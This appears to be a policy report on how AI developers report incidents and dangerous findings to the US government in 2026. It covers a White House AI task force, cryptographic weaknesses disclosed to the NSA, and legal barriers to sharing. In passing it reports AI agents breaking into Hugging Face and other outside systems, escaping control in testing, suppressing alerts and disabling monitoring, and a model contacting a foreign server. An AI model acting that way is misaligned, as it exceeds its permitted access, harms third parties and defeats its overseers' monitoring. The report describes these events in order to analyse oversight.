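Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. Its members also include the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

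The visa applications were its first case. On October 9, its leaders announced that Anthropic had contacted them that day, and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent repeats. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full. They also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the public. Such openness could be a problem in a more serious case, because an intelligence agency may not want a foreign one to learn which government system an AI agent got into.

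The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, Stan reported. That puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. MeriTalk and Ruberry instead count the 120 days from the announcement on October 4, which would put the deadline at about February 1.

The President's science advisers will study the dangers of AI on behalf of the task force. The study will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biology and other fields with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which presumably includes agents that escape their limits. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a working group on the accord.

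The early-warning system that Michael is building for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks matters most for incident reporting. Reports would go first to a Pentagon official and a task force led by the head of the intelligence community. CAISI's voluntary tests and the state laws offer no such direct route to defense and intelligence officials. Incident reports also raise fewer privacy problems than reports about hostile users, because they can describe what an agent did without including customers' conversations.

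The system will need a sensible threshold for what developers report. According to California's complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If every developer reported every such case and every new jailbreak, analysts would spend much of their time on false tips and unfinished forms. But they might not have heard about the Hugging Face incident under a threshold as high as SB 53's.

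Companies may also be cautious about reporting because of who receives the reports. Anthropic would have to send reports of its own failures to Michael, who wrote the risk assessment behind its designation as a supply chain risk. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies for deceptive claims about their products, so a developer's lawyers would want to know whether the agency could use an incident report as evidence.

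### Whether companies have to report

In its October 9 statement, the task force called reporting an obligation but did not specify a law that created it, a deadline in hours or a penalty. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement left enforcement unclear. Eight days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, which suggests that the statement had not already created a legal duty.

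The administration has ways to add legal force to incident reporting. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden's Commerce Department used for its AI survey, still allows the government to demand information from industry. The FTC might argue that a company deceived the public if it promised to report incidents and then hid them. Government contracts could require incident reporting. None of these is as clear as a statute, and the administration has not announced plans to use any of them for this purpose.

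A company might comply anyway, because developers know from the June withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the government can act quickly against a model. But this pressure works only on incidents that officials already know about or are likely to discover, so it does little about an incident recorded in a log that nobody has read.

Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but he has also called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that does not hold companies back. These aims can conflict, because people tend to be less candid with those who police them. Aviation regulators face the same problem, which is partly why NASA runs a confidential system that lets pilots report mistakes without sending them straight to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

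### How industry and critics responded

Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described the October instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, objected that the instruction set an expectation without a plan to enforce it. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization Palisade Research studies AI agents, had already argued after the Hugging Face attack that government oversight was necessary because companies racing one another would not otherwise invest enough in security.

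Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

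OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's disclosures partly support this, since its models also broke into outside systems during tests. But the disclosures do not rebut Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices.

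The suit relies partly on what OpenAI disclosed. Bonta cites the count of more than 80 incidents and the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to write down less and report later. Bonta could reasonably reply that a company should not escape responsibility for an attack by describing it afterward. Michael's system will have the same problem, because a report to the Pentagon could later become evidence in a state court.

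## The cryptography discoveries reported to the NSA, summer to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their unreleased models can break codes, and in recent months each found that some widely used encryption was weaker than was publicly known. They were looking for such weaknesses, whereas developers in 2026 were often slow to notice what their agents had done on other people's computers. Both companies told the government, which warned the country on December 2. The discoveries themselves are still secret, but the public record of how they led from a test to a decision in Washington is fuller than for any other developer's finding.

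### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans depend on it to start their cars, pay for groceries and message their families, according to the White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum to federal agencies. Related methods prove identity, letting a browser check that a website belongs to a bank, or a computer check that a software update came from the manufacturer. An attacker who could defeat the update check could get computers to install a false update as genuine.

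Much of this relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two large prime numbers. It is easy to work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. A computer can multiply primes with hundreds of digits almost instantly, but the best publicly known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long to recover them from the result. Nobody has proved that a quicker method is impossible, so cryptographers trust such problems mainly because many people have tried and failed to solve them.

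A quicker method would be much harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can usually repair its own product, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that relies on the same problem, and users have to switch to different mathematics. Researchers designed the replacement, post-quantum cryptography, to withstand quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could find the primes efficiently. Experts mostly expected that danger in the 2030s. The new worry is that AI will find shortcuts that work sooner, perhaps on ordinary computers.

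Upgrading encryption does not protect messages that a spy has already copied. The NSA says foreign adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires all Pentagon systems to use post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. But if the Pentagon uses older encryption in December 2026 to send a message that must stay secret for ten years, and a foreign agency records it, the message will still be at risk in 2036.

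### What is official and what comes from unnamed sources

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Since summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI about their progress | VandeHei, who names no sources; OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that they had told the government |
| Exact date not public | The NSA asks Anthropic and OpenAI to pause the research | Press reports; no public confirmation from the NSA |
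| December 2 | The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announce that companies have disclosed discoveries | Official statement |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies support the call to upgrade | Company statement |
| December 3 | A British cyber official calls the discovery new and valid | Named official |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found weaknesses separately | Company statement |

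The three agencies did not name the affected systems. The Paypers (2026) reported that they had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread threat later. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

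VandeHei made the strongest claim about the discoveries. He reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned only "weaknesses" that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They also said they would upgrade their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Such work is expensive and disruptive, so the new schedule is good evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously.

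In its technical guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to find and remove many encryption methods, none of them approved for those networks, but does not say that anyone has broken them. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. The NSA therefore probably does not think anyone can break those larger versions today.

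Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was less reassuring. According to Gongora, when someone asked him online what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." These are the two main families of methods that the post-quantum standards are already meant to replace, so Prince may have been giving practical advice rather than describing the discovery.

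Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum methods use. Its attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. The company wrote that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, although they lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, quoted an unnamed US official as saying the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this on December 5 and added that the weaknesses they had reported did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

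Confusing the two could do harm. For example, a hospital's technology manager who had read only about the lattice papers might conclude that the new encryption was no safer than the old and put off the upgrade.

### Why the warning reached people who could act

The companies noticed the weaknesses because they had run the right tests before releasing the models. The weaknesses were also easier to recognize than a biological risk, because mathematicians can often check a proposed shortcut by studying the proof or trying it on smaller numbers.

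The companies had less to lose by disclosing these weaknesses than by disclosing an accident. They had not created the weaknesses, whereas OpenAI had to admit that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Disclosure also posed little risk to privacy, because a mathematical result contains no customer conversations. The companies had a direct interest in getting the affected encryption replaced, because their own systems depended on it.

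Similar discoveries at rival companies also helped. Officials might have seen one company's claim as promotion for a new model, but they had more reason to believe it when they heard it from two or three competitors. A company that kept quiet would also have risked the government learning from a competitor that such discoveries were possible.

The NSA was an unusually good recipient because it could understand the finding and act on it. On December 2 it told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades and to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

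The government was also already moving to post-quantum cryptography, so officials could respond to the companies' discoveries by speeding up that work. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June because of the threat from quantum computers. The order requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures a year later, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). It also commits the government to helping operators of critical infrastructure, according to the text the White House published as *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*.

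OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep the details secret so that criminals would not learn how to break encryption, and the NSA wanted to keep the methods from foreign governments. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported the discoveries.

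### Who else was told, and when

If VandeHei's account is right, at least ten weeks passed between the first private disclosures and the public warning, even if the companies did not come forward until late September. During that time, the NSA published other advice on post-quantum cryptography, including an October 1 announcement, listed by the NSA (2026), that presented the work as a defense against quantum computing. A bank that read it would have had no reason to think AI had made the upgrade more urgent. But other governments would have learned from an earlier warning that there was something to find, while the NSA was still working on its assessment.

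Some infrastructure companies learned more than the public. "Yes, we were briefed on something," Prince wrote, adding that Cloudflare could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Gongora reports that the briefing came from AI companies, so businesses shared at least part of the warning privately. Cloudflare signed the December 2 statement of support along with Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It is not clear whether Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle had received similar briefings or just agreed with the government's advice.

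Operators of power grids, hospitals and railways may need early notice more than Cloudflare does. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said post-quantum methods already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, but the internal networks of some large organizations would take much more work. He compared the job to updating systems for the Y2K bug before 2000, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. British roads, railways and airports are reportedly among the most exposed infrastructure.

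In the United States, the three agencies promised to work more closely with companies in finance, energy, health care and other critical sectors. But their statement included no new deadlines, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography, so the companies still have to decide which systems to upgrade first without knowing where the new danger is greatest.

Britain evidently had more information. Whitehouse told reporters on December 3 that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). He thought Britain's timetable, which runs to 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else, was still sufficient. He did not say when Britain had learned of the discovery or from whom. There is no public evidence of what other allies knew. Australia's cyber agency joined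 the NSA and CISA on November 4 in publishing questions about post-quantum cryptography for organizations to ask their suppliers, but it could have done so without knowing about the discoveries.

Even less is public about what Congress was told. The agencies said on December 2 that they would continue to work with Congress, but did not say whether they had already told the intelligence committees about the discoveries. On November 18, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to warn that AI-enabled cyber threats were outpacing the country's defenses. They cited flaws in the PHP programming language, disruption to banks and a Chinese model's attempt to contact a server in China, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The reported examples do not include the cryptography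 discoveries. The senators may not have known about them, or they may have learned of them in a classified briefing and been unable to mention them in a public letter.

### The dispute over pausing the research

The New York Times revealed on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause the work. The agency wanted small teams in close contact with it to do any follow-up work, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* likewise described work that would continue only within narrowly defined teams. The NSA therefore seems to have wanted to control the research more than to end it completely.

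VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A Financial Times report, which Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) summarizes in Greek, put both companies' security at about the third level, or slightly below, on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. A company at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

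OpenAI and Anthropic answered that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the affected method, and cryptographers trust a method only after repeated attempts to break it have failed. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

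The companies are probably right that a pause could not keep China from getting the discoveries for long. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests other labs with similar models could do the same. CAISI estimated earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading US models, and less far behind in mathematics. Eight months would not be nearly enough to finish the upgrades that the federal government has scheduled for 2030 and 2031, although it might be enough to upgrade a few of the most sensitive networks.

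But this does not answer the concern about theft, because stealing a finished method could save China all of those months. Defenders also don't need a complete attack to know they should upgrade. Once the NSA was convinced the weaknesses were real, turning them into a practical way to break encryption might have helped a thief more than it helped American hospitals or banks.

The balance is different for research on the replacement methods, because it is much better to find a serious weakness in the new encryption before everyone has switched to it. Anthropic's lattice papers came from such research, and the company shared them with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. A pause on all cryptography research would have stopped this work too. Anthropic published the papers on November 30, which suggests that the request was narrower, that the company did not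 fully follow it, or that it had already finished the work.

It is unclear whether the companies paused. Khaleej Times, carrying an AFP story, interpreted the December 5 statement as a sign that they were still running encryption tests. The companies wrote that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they also promised stronger safeguards to keep commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They could be testing new models' abilities while limiting further work on the weaknesses they have already found.

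### Reporting a weakness to an agency that breaks codes

The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A developer that reports a weakness in encryption might expect the agency to help replace the affected method, but the agency could also use the weakness to read other governments' messages, which would give it a reason to delay a public warning.

The December warning is evidence against the simplest version of this fear. The NSA urged everyone, including its own targets, to upgrade to encryption that would be harder for it to break. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

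Still, the NSA did not have to give up all of the discoveries' intelligence value. Some foreign governments will take years to upgrade, and the methods are not public. CBS News noted that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store encrypted data they can't yet read. If the discoveries eventually lead to a practical attack, the NSA could use it on that data even after every target has upgraded. There is no public evidence that it plans to do so.

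Developers may also have ties to the NSA's offensive work. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive hacking. It was unclear whether the engineers were helping with actual operations. A company with such ties may find it easier to reach the right official, but outsiders may be less willing to trust its judgment about what should stay secret.

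The NSA's history makes some people suspicious of its advice. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had created a flawed random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG and pushed it into a government standard. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so someone who can predict the numbers may work out the keys. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014.

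In June 2015, the House voted 383–43 for an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie that would have barred NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA or the CIA "to alter cryptographic or computer standards". The amendment was not in the final bill. On December 5, 2026, Massie predicted that AI would inevitably discover the government's secret backdoors, if it had not already. He gave no evidence that any exist in current standards. But if he is right about what AI can do, a hidden weakness is now riskier for the NSA than when only a few mathematicians could have found it.

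The government's procedure for these decisions is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, agencies submit flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA provides the secretariat and is responsible for submitting flaws in cryptography it has certified or approved. A review board includes the Pentagon and the CIA, but also the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want a flaw fixed. Its members consider how many people a flaw affects, whether adversaries are likely to find it, how easily users can protect themselves, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or law enforcement.

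The board can advise people on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, which is roughly what the government did on December 2. However, no official has publicly confirmed that the AI companies' discoveries went through the process.

If they did, the similar discoveries at several companies should have counted heavily in favor of a warning, because the board must consider whether an adversary could find the same thing. The companies also had more influence than the charter accounts for. The government can keep its own discovery secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about the weaknesses and could have warned the public themselves.

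A confidentiality agreement could weaken this protection. The charter allows exceptions to the normal review when an agreement with a private or foreign partner limits what the government may disclose. A developer that asks for strict confidentiality to keep its methods from leaking might unintentionally give an agency a reason to withhold the weakness from the full board.

The companies reportedly told CAISI as well. Telling a second agency makes it harder for the NSA to keep a weakness to itself. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, sets federal encryption standards and does not break foreign codes. But NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, so a second recipient helps only if it has experts who can challenge the NSA's judgment.

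## Legal, secrecy and staffing barriers that remain

The cryptography discoveries were unusually easy to pass on because they contained no customer's messages and the NSA employs many of the people best able to check them. Reporting a suspicious group of accounts, or a model that can help with a pathogen, is harder. Secrecy rules may keep the developer from seeing why the finding matters, and the law may limit whom it can tell.

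### Intelligence that developers can't see

Secrecy is most harmful when a developer has to recognize a threat in its own records. Suppose the CIA learns that a foreign weapons institute can't keep a biological material stable in storage. That same month, six accounts send an American company's model 40 questions about storing proteins. Vaccine researchers ask similar questions every day, so the company's classifiers don't flag the accounts. The CIA's analysts can't see the company's logs, and the company's investigators, who can, have never heard of the institute.

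CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argued that the government's intelligence could help developers judge such risks, but acknowledged that some of it would be too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods. For example, if the institute heard that an American company had started looking for questions about storage, it might realize that one of its own staff had talked.

The government could clear the company's investigators to see the intelligence, but an agency or a cleared company has to sponsor each employee's application. The process is also slow, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI report that supplies the times in this table.

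| Kind of access | Typical wait | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret clearance | Several months | Too low for the most sensitive intelligence |
| Top secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a category that needs extra approval | At least six months, often a year or more | The holder still needs a reason to see each report |
| Interim clearance | Several months less than a full one | Some agencies restrict it so heavily that it is of little use |
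| Existing clearance, when the holder moves to another agency | Weeks or months | Agencies apply different standards, for instance on past drug use |

In May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that AI models' performance was doubling every four months. At that rate, performance would double three times while an employee waited a year for a top secret clearance.

Many employees can't apply for a security clearance, because only US citizens can hold one and immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI researchers. The government can give a foreigner with rare skills a "limited access authorization" for some secret material, but the rules exclude intelligence reports.

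Even fully cleared employees can read top secret intelligence only in an accredited room, known as a SCIF, and on approved computers cut off from the internet. The company's logs are on its ordinary machines, so an investigator who searched them for a classified term would be putting classified information on an unapproved computer. Hersman says existing bodies for sharing AI information can't provide classified computers or staff with high enough clearances.

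A tear line partly solves this problem. An analyst writes the full report at the top of a page and, below a line, a shorter version with a lower classification or none. Officials can tear off the lower part and give it to people who aren't allowed to see the rest. In the CIA example, the analyst might name the institute, the material and the source above the line, and say below it only that a foreign program might want help storing biological materials. This would protect the source, but thousands of innocent conversations would match the description. The agency that collected the intelligence usually has to approve the wording, and its officials have good reason to cut the details an investigator needs.

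Officials can also arrange a one-time read-in, which gives a person without a full clearance access to one set of secrets, usually for a single briefing. Reuters reported in 2013 that the FBI had given scores of bank executives temporary clearances so it could tell them who was responsible for a wave of attacks on American banks' websites. An AI company's head of security could learn about the weapons institute the same way, but could not then tell the engineers what to look for.

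There is some direct evidence that classification gets in the way. *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Bill Streilein, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, called classification a barrier to sharing data with industry and "more of a policy challenge" than a technical one. Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows what a developer can do with a version of classified information that its staff are allowed to see. No public case shows a developer missing a particular threat because it lacked a clearance, but officials would probably keep such a case secret.

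### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them.

In theory, a model could produce Restricted Data by combining published physics papers. The engineer running the test would then have that data on an ordinary computer, with no clearance to read it and no reliable way to tell whether it was correct. Emailing the transcript to CAISI from an ordinary account would be unlawful because it would contain nuclear secrets. Deleting the transcript would be safer for the engineer, but the government would not learn what the model had produced.

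Courts have not settled how far the law applies to information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The workaround is for the National Nuclear Security Administration to run the tests itself in a classified environment, as it has done with Claude. The company then learns only what the agency can release about the results. The tests must also be arranged in advance, so this doesn't help an engineer who comes across a dangerous answer by accident. The government does not appear to have prosecuted anyone for running such tests on an AI model, so the deterrent effect has been argued but not observed.

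### Export controls on weapons-related findings

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, including some knowledge of how to produce pathogens and chemical weapons. Willful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Hersman argues that a lab may therefore find it safer to keep quiet about a weapons-related finding than to share it.

An American employee who gives a finding to an American official inside the United States is not exporting anything, so export rules are more likely to cause trouble inside the company. Suppose one of its biologists gets a model to describe a dangerous production method, and the colleague best able to check it is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Under the deemed export rule, showing that colleague the transcript could count as sending it to India. (The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with green cards, although they can't hold clearances.)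 Sending the transcript to the UK AI Security Institute would be an export in the ordinary sense. The rules therefore mainly hinder companies trying to recognize a threat and officials who want allied experts to help them understand it.

The company can ask the Commerce Department for a license, but a decision may take up to 90 days, three times as long as the June 2026 order gives the government to test a model. Published knowledge is exempt, though it is unclear whether the exemption covers a new combination of published facts produced by a model. Since 2022, the controls on technology for intrusion software have also exempted the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyber incidents, but biology and chemistry have no comparable exemption.

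There is no public example of the government penalizing a developer under these rules for reporting a danger. But the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic's two models offline, which has probably made other companies' lawyers more cautious.

### Antitrust limits on pooling findings

Antitrust law can hinder AI developers both when they try to recognize a shared threat and when they decide what to disclose. Suppose three developers each suspect that their next model can break into industrial control systems. They want to compare test results, warn the NSA together and agree that none of them will release a model for 60 days. Competitors may usually exchange technical details of an attack for security purposes, but an agreement to hold back products is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

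In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to reassure companies by declaring that properly designed sharing of information on cyberattacks was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or business plans. It does not necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate on the pace of development, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement also gave companies no safe harbor, meaning a legal promise that sharing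 in a set way will not expose them to liability.

Private plaintiffs can sue even if the government sees no problem. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of customers nationwide. They argued that the public exchange was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

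The antitrust suit poses little threat to reporting itself, because a company that warns the NSA on its own makes no agreement with a competitor. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also noted that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. But the suit gives companies a reason to avoid planning a joint response to a danger they have all found.

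Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Antitrust officials were also skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thought regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or protecting established companies from competition. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern, Mondaq reported. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance.

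Companies have several ways to limit the antitrust risk. They can report separately and let the government compare the results, which is roughly what happened with the cryptography discoveries. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, though its answer doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. A federal law on joint research can reduce the damages companies might owe, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes such laws as only partial protection for a joint slowdown.

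Antitrust is one of the few legal barriers with evidence of an effect, because uncertainty about the rules reportedly limited what developers told one another about distillation. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing agreement with antitrust in mind. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting threats, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum reports that the exchanges have led to concrete security improvements at member companies, so the uncertainty has not stopped sharing altogether.

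### Handing over users' conversations

A developer may be sure that a user is dangerous and still be unable to give the NSA the conversations that prove it. The main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that carry or store people's communications may hand over voluntarily. Courts have not settled exactly how the act, which predates chatbots, applies to them, but a cautious lawyer will assume that it does. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the act also protects foreigners' messages, so it may cover a hostile user in Beijing.

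The act's exceptions let a company disclose messages with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The property exception could cover someone stealing from the company, and the emergency exception could cover a user about to attack a hospital. Neither clearly covers a group that might be a year away from making a weapon.

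In that case, the developer can describe the pattern without including the messages, or tell the FBI enough for it to seek a search warrant. But an analyst will find it hard to check a description without the messages, and a judge will require probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. The act also lets a company share some account records, such as names and payment details, more freely with another company than with a government agency, so a competitor may learn who was behind an account before the FBI does.

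Privacy law affects AI developers when they look for a lawful way to report a threat. It doesn't stop all reporting, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both told authorities about hostile users. The companies haven't published what they left out of those reports, so outsiders can't tell how much they withheld because of the law.

### Public records requests

Once a developer gives a document to a federal agency, anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. A company might send CAISI the exact wording of a jailbreak that it hasn't yet fixed, and a journalist or a competitor could then request the file. The possibility of such requests makes companies less willing to disclose threats or put the details in writing.

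An agency can refuse a request for records that are classified or contain confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use, ruling that it covers information a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies normally have to let the company object before they release such a record. But the agency decides only after someone requests the record, so the company can't be certain when it makes a report that the report will stay private. The fear of disclosure is also based on argument, as there is no known case of a records request exposing a developer's security finding.

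### What the 2015 sharing act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these obstacles, but only for cyber threats. It lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Information shared under the act is exempt from public records requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privileges such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The act also limits regulators' use of the information and includes an antitrust exemption. It overrides privacy laws if the company first removes personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat.

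The strongest protection is immunity from lawsuits over the sharing, but a company reporting to the government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to get it. A company that goes straight to the NSA keeps the public records exemption but in most cases not the immunity. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* describes the act as protecting companies that share data with the NSA, which is only partly true. The act allows the president to open a similar channel at another agency but expressly rules out the Pentagon and the NSA. Homeland Security must pass reports on quickly to both the Pentagon and the DNI's office, so the information should still reach them.

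The act protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" describes or identifies things such as malicious software, a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control. A "defensive measure" is a technique for detecting or stopping a threat. The table shows how these definitions apply to what a developer might know. No court appears to have ruled on whether they cover AI findings.

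| Finding | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Malware and web addresses that a hacker used | Yes |
| An unfixed flaw in another company's software | Yes |
| Technical traces left by someone who stole a model's weights | Yes |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Probably, as a security vulnerability |
| A jailbreak | Perhaps, if a model's safeguards count as a security control |
| Thousands of accounts copying a model's answers | Uncertain, because the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms; stolen passwords or payment cards would strengthen the case |
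| A test showing that an unreleased model is good at hacking | Doubtful, because it describes an ability and not a threat to a particular system |
| A test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen | No |

The act therefore covers threat intelligence much better than capability evaluations. A developer might hold one report about a hacker who misused its model and another about the same model's skill in biology, and have immunity only for sending the first.

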